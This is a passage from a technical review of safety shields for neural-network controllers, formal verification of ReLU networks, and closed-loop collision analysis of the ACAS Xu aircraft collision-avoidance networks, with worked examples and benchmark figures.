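The advantage in interventions varies more between systems. CartPole with the smaller network accounts for 63% of the total reduction, while the two methods intervene almost equally often on the shorter pendulum and the platoon.

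Shi and colleagues also report that Aegis's synthesis time stays fairly stable as networks grow, whereas VRL's rises sharply. But in the two CartPole systems, which differ only in their networks, increasing the network from 0.7 million to 7 million neurons added 104 seconds to Aegis's synthesis time and 108 seconds to VRL's.

Two further experiments removed parts of Aegis. The regulator's original, unrefined controller with a tuned λ left an average of 43 unsafe runs per 1,000. The refined controller with a random λ left 117, more than the 79 without any shield.

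A badly chosen threshold can therefore make a system more dangerous. The extra failures must come from intermediate values of λ, where control passes back and forth, because the proven controller would always be in charge if λ were zero and the network would be if it were very large. Each intervention puts the plant on a new path, which Shi and colleagues note can contain dangers the network alone would not have met.

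### Few interventions and slow settling

The shield intervened an average of 313 times in five million decisions, or about once in 16,000. Yet the average settling time rose from 13.3 steps to 23.6, close to the linear controller's 25.1, so the shield removed 87% of the network's advantage over that controller.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If each intervention fell in a different run, 687 of the 1,000 runs would have none and would proceed exactly as they would without a shield. The other 313 would each have to take about 33 steps longer to produce the increase in the average, so they would settle much more slowly than the linear controller does by itself.

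The timing of the shield's overrides may explain part of the loss. The first few dozen steps mostly decide a run, so one override there can matter more than thousands of untouched decisions after the plant has settled. Switching between controllers may also delay settling, just as it apparently causes failures when λ is random. The average for the unshielded network may also leave out runs that failed. The shield would prevent those failures, and the runs, which probably start from difficult states, would then have their long settling times included in the average. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a general trade-off between safety and stability, but that doesn't explain its size.

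Whatever the cause, the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much a shield reduces performance. An engineer has to measure the shielded system's performance directly and, given these averages, might decide that saving 1.5 steps doesn't justify keeping the network.

### Proving the threshold safe

Aegis's proof covers only the linear controller on the estimated model. The only evidence for the network's actions that pass the check comes from the simulated runs.

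A further argument could close this gap without access to the network's weights. Let e be the difference between the network's action and the linear controller's. The shield keeps |e| at or below λ whatever the network does. The shielded system therefore behaves like the linear controller with a bounded disturbance, and control theory has standard methods for bounding its effect.

For the vehicle in its lane, the action is u = −x + e, so

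x′ = 0.9x + 0.1e.

Suppose x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. From any x in this range, the distance from 0 after one step is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1λ = 0.45 + 0.1λ. This is within the limit if λ ≤ 0.5, and the same reasoning then applies to every later step, whichever network is used.

With λ = 0.59 it fails. If a network always steered 0.59 more than the linear controller, the vehicle would move from the centre towards x = 0.59 and pass 0.5 on the 18th step without triggering an intervention. The quadcopter's threshold is also 0.59, but the quadcopter is a different plant, so this example doesn't show that its shield is unsafe. The paper contains no such bound for any of the eight systems.

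The same calculation can allow for errors in the model. If the estimate of x′ may be wrong by up to 0.01, λ must be at most 0.4. If it may be wrong by 0.05, λ must be zero, which leaves the network no influence.

With more state variables, the worst-case effect of e on a limit is λ times a sum of terms, one for each past step at which the network could have deviated. The terms shrink if the linear controller is stable, so an engineer can compute the largest λ for which the limit provably holds before running the Bayesian search, then restrict the search to smaller values. The shield may then intervene more often than one tuned by simulation alone.

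A single threshold for all states is crude. At x = 0, the vehicle could tolerate a deviation of 5 for one step, ten times the provable λ. A shield that predicts the next state, as VRL's does, can allow this, but it needs a model of the plant at runtime.

Aegis also requires the safe region to be convex, so it can't handle an obstacle in the middle of the allowed space. Shi and colleagues say VRL has the same restriction because its solver uses convex optimisation. That seems mistaken, because although the search for a certificate's coefficients has to be convex, a fourth-degree polynomial can enclose a region with a hole or two separate regions.

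### Plants with finitely many states

If no linear model fits, an engineer can model the plant as a Markov decision process by dividing its behaviour into a finite number of states and listing the probability of each next state after each action. If the states are fine enough, the model can represent sharp turns, collisions and other abrupt changes as easily as smooth motion.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that turns such a model into a shield. It computes the risk of taking action a in state s as

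risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ if every later action is as safe as possible. For example, if an action leads to a state with m = 0.05 in 10% of cases and to a completely safe state otherwise, its risk is 0.005.

The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. The action in the example would pass with δ = 0.01 but not with δ = 0.001. If every action exceeds δ, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

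The user has to write the model in the language of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems, and supply a function that converts each observation into one of the model's states. To make this easier to learn, Pranger and Könighofer provide small grid worlds for which the software writes the model automatically.

In one of these worlds, an agent has to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Shielded agents with δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In a second world, an opponent patrols the grid. The shield treated it as an adversary that might make any move, and with δ = 0 the agent learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively. Each result averages only five training runs.

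TempestPy stores every state explicitly, which restricts it to small models. A finite model also requires the person who divides up the states to justify the division. If one state combines a safe situation with a dangerous one, the computed risk may be wrong for both.

### Small risks that add up

The threshold δ applies to one action at a time. If an agent walks along a cliff edge where each step carries a 1% chance of falling and stepping away is always safe, a shield with δ = 0.01 allows every step along the edge. The agent then has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps.

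Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the whole run and leave alone every policy that already respects that limit.

An example shows why. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that always ends in failure. The overall probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action only in the first room meets this limit, but one that takes it in both rooms always fails. The two policies behave identically in the first room, so a shield that observes only that room must either block a policy that is safe overall or commit to blocking the dangerous action in the second room.

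One response is to assume the worst about what the policy would do elsewhere. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, shields built this way allowed the same actions as a classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk. Shields built on the best-case assumption blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but their safety guarantee was weaker. Another construction uses a log of past histories and actions to decide which risks to allow. It keeps the overall risk limit and becomes more permissive as the log grows, but the log may need to be very large.

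*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a way around the impossibility result by giving the policy an extra task. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. Before each step, it must assign a budget to each possible next state so that the probability-weighted average doesn't exceed its current budget. In the coin example, the agent could assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, for an average of 0.5. The shield would then allow the dangerous action in the first room and block it in the second.

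This guarantees that the whole run stays within the limit, and any safe policy can pass unchanged if it divides the budget suitably. But a finished controller from a vendor returns only an action, so an engineer would have to add a rule for dividing the budget to shield it this way. A poor rule would block actions that were safe overall.

### Estimating the probabilities

So far we have assumed that the probabilities in the finite model are known. If they aren't, an engineer can estimate them by counting how often each action leads to each next state. *Robust Shielding* puts a confidence interval around each estimate and builds the shield for the worst probabilities within those intervals. The safety guarantee holds for the real plant if every interval contains the true probability.

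The number of samples needed depends on how rare the dangerous transitions are. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all of them together. Splitting the 5% equally gives each transition's confidence interval an error probability of 0.00005. If a dangerous transition never occurs in n samples, its probability could still be as high as about 10.6/n, compared with 3/n for a single test at 95% confidence. This upper bound is about 10% after 100 samples and 0.1% after 10,000. In a model with 1,000 states and four actions in each, sampling every state-action pair 10,000 times takes 40 million simulated steps.

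The count alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. The engineer has to know in advance which transitions exist, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

*Robust Shielding* tested its shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With too few samples, the intervals, set for 95% confidence, were so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement in one version of Pacman. When a shield did exist, it met the requirement, and the shielded policies earned more reward as the number of samples increased.

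Shields that used the estimated probabilities without intervals often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each safety test used only 15 episodes, so the proof is the main support for the robust shields.

A simulator that can start from any state makes this sampling possible. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) instead use a fixed record of an existing policy's behaviour. They assume that the engineer knows which transitions exist and which states are unsafe. They build a shield from the record and use it to restrict the search for a better policy, so training requires no new interaction with the plant.

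On four benchmarks, the shielded search improved both average and worst-case performance, mostly when there was little data. The intervals are wider than necessary for rare events. Under the same assumptions as before, 10,000 samples leave a margin of about 2.3 percentage points around every estimate, even for a transition that never occurred. The shield also ignores risks the policy has already taken, so small risks can add up.

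### Learning the shield during use

An agent may have neither a simulator nor a record of earlier behaviour. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with only the list of possible transitions. The agent records what happens as it learns its task, and receives a new shield after every 1,000 episodes.

A cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions as well as those with a record of failures, so the agent never collects the data that would show an unfamiliar action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. This improved the final policy in some environments, but it means the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

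The experiments covered five environments with 202 to 2,000 states, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, 99.2% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. A shield that used the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, with an average reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield had a similar rate of unsafe episodes, 3.9%, but an average reward of only 8.27.

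How far ahead the shield looks can matter more than how well it estimates the probabilities. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead allowed the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. Looking 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero but lowered the reward from 9.57 to 5.12. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% but cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

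Assuming the worst didn't always produce the safest policy. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the cautious shield kept the agent on the first acceptable route it had found, because better routes remained uncertain. About 8% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. Updating more often didn't reliably help either, and no update interval was best in all five environments.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) replaces the invariant with a probabilistic version for plants with continuous states. From every state in the set, some sequence of actions must keep the system inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The method estimates this set from recorded transitions. It requires the transition probabilities to be linear in a list of features, but the features can be nonlinear functions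 of the state, so the plant itself doesn't have to be linear. The engineer has to know suitable features and supply a small safe set to start from.

The guarantee also requires two independent datasets, one to find a candidate set and the other to check it. If both steps used the same data, the search could favour a set that looked safe only because of chance patterns in the sample.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the car's position and velocity into a grid of 6,000 points and used 108 features. With the shield, the number of training runs without a violation rose from 9 to 30 out of 30 for each of two learning algorithms. That result alone is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per run. The experiments also used a hand-tuned confidence setting instead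 of the one in the theory.

The shield's effect on performance depended on the learning algorithm. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN, which uses a neural network, but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA, which here used a linear formula. The car needs speed to climb the hill, and the shield restricts fast movement near the edge of the safe set.

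## Proving properties of the network alone: ACAS Xu collision avoidance

The direct alternative to a shield is to prove properties of the network itself. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks are small, their inputs have a clear physical meaning, and a wrong output could contribute to a crash.

### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that alerts pilots to other aircraft nearby. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the recommended action for each combination of sensor readings in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB.

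The system receives seven quantities:

- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- the angle θ to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading;
- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the aircraft's own;
- the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int;
- the time τ until they lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees a second). A network gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

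Earlier certification work on ACAS X included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, we could only conclude from the rule in the first section that the failure rate was below two in a million. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out wrong advisories for every input in a region, including inputs between the tested points.

### A property as a set of constraints

One of their ten properties concerns a head-on encounter. In words, if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The input constraints are

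1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians
ψ ≥ 3.10 radians
v_own ≥ 980 feet per second
v_int ≥ 960 feet per second

and the output constraint is that "clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and two aircraft on exactly opposite headings would have ψ = π.

A verifier negates the output constraint and searches this region for a counterexample, an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

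Writing the right property takes judgement. Katz and colleagues checked the property above on 42 networks and left out the other three, for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft had at least 60 seconds before losing vertical separation. Later tools found counterexamples in all three, but "clear of conflict" may be a reasonable advisory with that much time left. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this later proved acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

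### Bounds and branches

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, x), so it passes on a positive number unchanged (the active case) and replaces a negative one with zero (the inactive case). Once every unit's case is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard linear-programming solver can quickly check the property. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds on the units' values to try to rule out one of the two cases for most units.

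Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x).

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a range through each operation. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does relu(x + 1), while relu(x) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2]. This range is sound but too wide, because the method ignores the connection between the two terms. The first term reaches 2 only when x = 1, and then the second term is 1, not 0.

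We can find the true range by splitting the input range at 0 and keeping the formulas instead of just the ranges. For x ≤ 0, the second unit is inactive, so y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. For x ≥ 0, both units are active, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1]. Splitting alone isn't enough, because interval arithmetic for x ≥ 0 still gives an upper bound of 2.

A verifier can also bound an undecided unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above any line αx with α between 0 and 1. The first unit is always active here, so y is at most x + 1 − αx. This bound reaches 2 with α = 0, but is exactly 1 with α = 1. The upper line gives y ≥ (x + 1)/2, so y is at least 0. Choosing α = 1 therefore gives the true range, 0 to 1, without any split.

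Lines aren't always enough. For

y = relu(x) − relu(x − ½)

on the same inputs, the true range is [0, ½], but the best lines of this kind give [−¼, ¾]. If the property is y ≤ 0.6, these bounds don't settle it. The verifier then splits on the first unit. For x ≤ 0 both units are inactive and y = 0. For x ≥ 0 the first is active, and the line x − ½ below the second gives y ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. The property holds in both branches, and the verifier never had to split on the second unit.

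This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for each branch, discards every branch where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again, either by fixing the case of another unit or by dividing the range of an input. It stops when no branches are left or when it finds a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition described below, works this way. Its α part adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, and its β part builds the conditions from earlier splits into the bound calculation. Graphics processors speed up the calculation.

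### Reluplex and its solving times

Reluplex, introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output equals its input when the input is between 0 and 1, and ask whether the output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it then raises one unit's output to 0.5, though that unit's input is still zero. It repairs the mismatch by raising the unit's input, which requires a network input of 0.5. All the constraints now hold, so the output can be at least 0.5, and Reluplex has shown this without splitting. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. In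 the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the resulting bounds to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple properties of the same networks. Two solvers solved none, two solved two properties each, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

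The ten realistic properties took much longer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
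| Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
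| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Distant intruder, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Excluding timeouts, this comes to about ten days of computing. The violated property in the eighth row exposed a real fault, where the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

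A larger input region takes much longer to verify because it leaves more units undecided and so requires more splits. Another experiment tested whether changing each component of an input by up to δ could alter the advisory. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01, 221 seconds with δ = 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, with δ = 0.1.

### How the tools perform now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, each pairing one network with one property, and a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools solved every instance, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

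α,β-CROWN typically needed between 6 and 9 seconds per instance, of which about 6 were start-up time. For the first property in the table above, Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on each network it could solve. The property that Reluplex couldn't settle, about strong turns at large vertical separation, turned out to be false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement, since α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor. But the tool nnenum used only ordinary processors and still finished most instances in one to three seconds.

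α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95%) across the competition's 16 main benchmarks. Of these, 1,080 came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, so the overall rate is a poor measure of performance on larger networks. The table shows results for six benchmarks separately.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Instances | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
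| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 480 s | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 87.5% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ViT networks are small transformers, which use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of their instances than of TinyImageNet's, though the TinyImageNet network has about 50 times as many weights. It also solved all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude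 cases that a basic bounding method could already prove, so a typical instance for these networks would be easier than the percentages suggest. The traffic-sign result contains no proofs, because all 43 solved instances had counterexamples.

These figures may already be out of date, since the next round's results were due to be presented in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

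Verifiers can also have bugs. One benchmark consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Rounding is another problem. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic didn't guarantee soundness, and in 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

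For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, proving an open-loop property now takes less computing than building a shield, which took Aegis at least 14 seconds. This counts against Shi and colleagues' general claim that shields take less computing. However, a shield is meant to keep the whole closed loop safe, which is a much stronger result than proving a property of one advisory.

### Why the worst case stays hard

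Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network once, but a fast way to find counterexamples in any network would also give fast ways to solve thousands of other problems that seem to have no fast solution.

The proof translates one such problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

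y = 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)).

The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can equal n.

The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, though a network accepts any number in between. One way to ensure this is to restrict each input x to the range from 0 to 1 and require x − relu(2x − 1) to be zero, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues' published condition for this step also allows x = 0.5, but the error is easy to fix and the theorem still holds.

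Because verification is NP-complete, every verifier will be slow on some networks if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, but these needn't include the ones engineers use. On the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, a negligible fraction of the 2^300 combinations. Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be manageable. VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and three tools solved them all. Ruling out a counterexample can still be much harder than finding one. A fourth tool, PyRAT, found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

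NP-completeness also doesn't establish how slow the worst case must be. To bound it, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. Combined with the translation above, the hypothesis would imply that the worst-case time for verification grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

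In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, but much faster than any polynomial. Lower bounds on verification that assume the hypothesis, including the exponential one just described, are therefore no longer supported. The proof of NP-completeness is unaffected because it doesn't use the hypothesis.

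A weaker form of the lower bound may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying instead on an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and proves it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. If that hypothesis holds, the same translation implies that no verifier can handle every network with m ReLUs in 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps.

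None of this makes verifiers faster in practice. The translation turns formulas into networks, so a better 3-SAT algorithm doesn't automatically yield a better verifier. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) also estimates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than any computer could store.

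### What the proofs need and what they leave out

All the methods that produce proofs need the network's weights, because they use them to compute every bound and linear formula. One entrant in VNN-COMP 2025, SobolBox, treated the networks as black boxes. It ran them on well-spread sample inputs, searched from there for extreme outputs, and declared a property true if it found no violation. On ACAS Xu it gave the right answer for 161 of 186 instances and a wrong answer for one. But on safeNLP the organisers counted 403 of its 1,031 answers as wrong after allowing for small rounding differences.

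Although the ACAS Xu proofs use the network's weights, they cover one decision at a time and leave out how the aircraft move. In the head-on property, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. If the aircraft the network advises is flying at 980 feet per second and immediately begins a strong turn, it moves only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The network can therefore satisfy the property and still give its advice too late to prevent a collision.

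The property also allows a turn in either direction. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy it at every step while the aircraft flew almost straight ahead. Each advisory becomes an input to the next decision, so the system may use a different one of the 45 networks at each step, and a proof about one network doesn't cover the whole sequence of decisions.

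An engineer can include some of the motion by building the plant's equations into the network given to the verifier. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier checks whether a set of states, itself described by a neural network, is invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six.

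The ten ACAS Xu properties contain no equations for the aircraft's motion. To verify that following the networks' advisories keeps aircraft apart, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of the ACAS X table that looked for regions where no collision can occur. Other researchers later analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together and found encounters that end in a collision.

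## Running the network on every rounded input: collisions in ACAS Xu

The analysis that found these collisions builds on exhaustive testing of a network with rounded inputs. An engineer who rounds every input to a grid can prove or disprove any open-loop property of the rounded system by running the network once on each grid point. This requires only the network's outputs.

### Rounding the inputs

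Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed this method for ACAS Xu. They put a rounding function q in front of the network f, so that the controller computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The function moves each of the five inputs to the nearest value in the lookup table that the network replaces. The table has 32 distances, 41 angles to the intruder, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes

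32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 grid points.

On one processor core, running every rounded input took 0.384 seconds for a network with 250 hidden units and 0.866 seconds for one with 700. A program can store the outputs and check any number of properties against them without running the network again.

Jia and Rinard checked 60 grid points in 0.002 seconds for the property about a nearby intruder after a "weak right" advisory. Reluplex had taken 28 hours on that property, but the comparison is loose because they had to train their own networks, as the original training data weren't public. On their larger network, however, the verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds.

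Some of the points that need checking are easy to miss, because an input inside a property's range can round to a grid value outside it. This property covers angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, a range that contains two grid values, −0.314 and −0.157. But an angle of −0.395 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the range. The 60 points appear to omit this third value, and including it would bring the total to 90. The extra runs take almost no time, and without them the proof doesn't cover the angles that round to −0.471.

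The method works for any network architecture. If the engineer runs the network on the same hardware and software as the aircraft, the results also avoid the floating-point errors that affect some verifiers. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) instead seek proofs that allow for such errors and establish safety over unlimited time. Enumeration requires a deterministic policy, and anything the policy remembers, such as ACAS Xu's previous advisory, must count as an input.

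The proof is about f(q(x)), so the deployed system has to include the rounding layer. In Jia and Rinard's tests, the layer added about 2% to the running time. Someone who bought the controller without its weights could also add the layer, because it sits in front of the network. The drawback is that the controller takes the same action for every state in a grid cell, and its action may jump at the boundary between two cells. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable for ACAS Xu because advisories from the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively in earlier simulations.

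### Storing the errors

Enumeration finds every grid point where the network is wrong, so an engineer can correct them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared 40 turn networks with the original table at 53,792 points each, and nine climb networks at 4,053,465 points each. Wherever a network disagreed with the table, they stored the table's advisory in a small list that the system checks before it runs the network.

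On average, the networks were correct at 99.65% of points for turns and 97.77% for climbs. Including the lists, the turn system takes about 5 MB and the climb system about 230 MB, compared with at least 4 GB for a version that uses only tables. A poor network can still give a correct system, but it needs a longer list. In the climb system, the list already takes over 99% of the memory.

Christensen and colleagues argue that this exhaustive check meets several objectives in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning. One objective is to set limits on how far a network's performance can fall on inputs outside its training data, and here there are no such inputs. But the check guarantees only that the system agrees with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the system's advice will too.

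### Working backwards from a collision

Checking whether advice leads to a collision requires modelling the aircraft's motion. The ACAS Xu benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still covers only open-loop properties, which leave that motion out. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop for all 45 networks.

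In Bak and Tran's analysis, an encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the networks' range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. The starting states cover a much larger area than the collisions, so Bak and Tran start from the collisions and compute which earlier states could have led to them, a method they call backreachability.

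Only the relative positions of the aircraft matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin and flying due east when the collision happens. Bak and Tran divide the possible collisions into cells that span 500 feet of position in each direction, 100 feet per second of each aircraft's speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. The ownship, the aircraft that receives the advice, can be in one of four position cells. The total is

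4 positions × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 advisories × 2 = 1,267,200 cells.

The final factor of 2 separates encounters at a constant shared altitude from those in which the aircraft's altitudes converge. For each cell, the program then works as follows:

1. It takes the advisory in force during the last second and computes the set of states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
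2. The advisory before that one determines which network was in use. For each of the five possibilities, the program runs the corresponding network on every rounded state that overlaps the set.
3. It keeps the states where the network gives the advisory from step 1. The others can't have led to this collision.
4. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the program has found a path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise it goes back another second from the states that remain. When none remain, no encounter can end in this cell.

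If the search ends without a valid start for every cell, the rounded closed loop is safe.

Step 1 involves no approximation. While the ownship turns at a constant rate c, its position (x, y) and velocity (u, v) follow

ẋ = u, ẏ = v, u̇ = −cv, v̇ = cu.

These equations are linear, so multiplying by one matrix moves an entire set of states back by a second. They wouldn't be linear in the distances and angles that the networks receive, so Bak and Tran round the state in x and y coordinates and then calculate the network's inputs from the rounded state. This is state quantization, unlike Jia and Rinard's input quantization.

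If the network gives the required advisory on all the rounded states that overlap a set, the program keeps the set whole. Otherwise it cuts the set along the cell boundaries and follows each remaining piece separately. Keeping sets whole where possible slows the growth in the number of pieces as the search goes further back.

### Collisions in the original system

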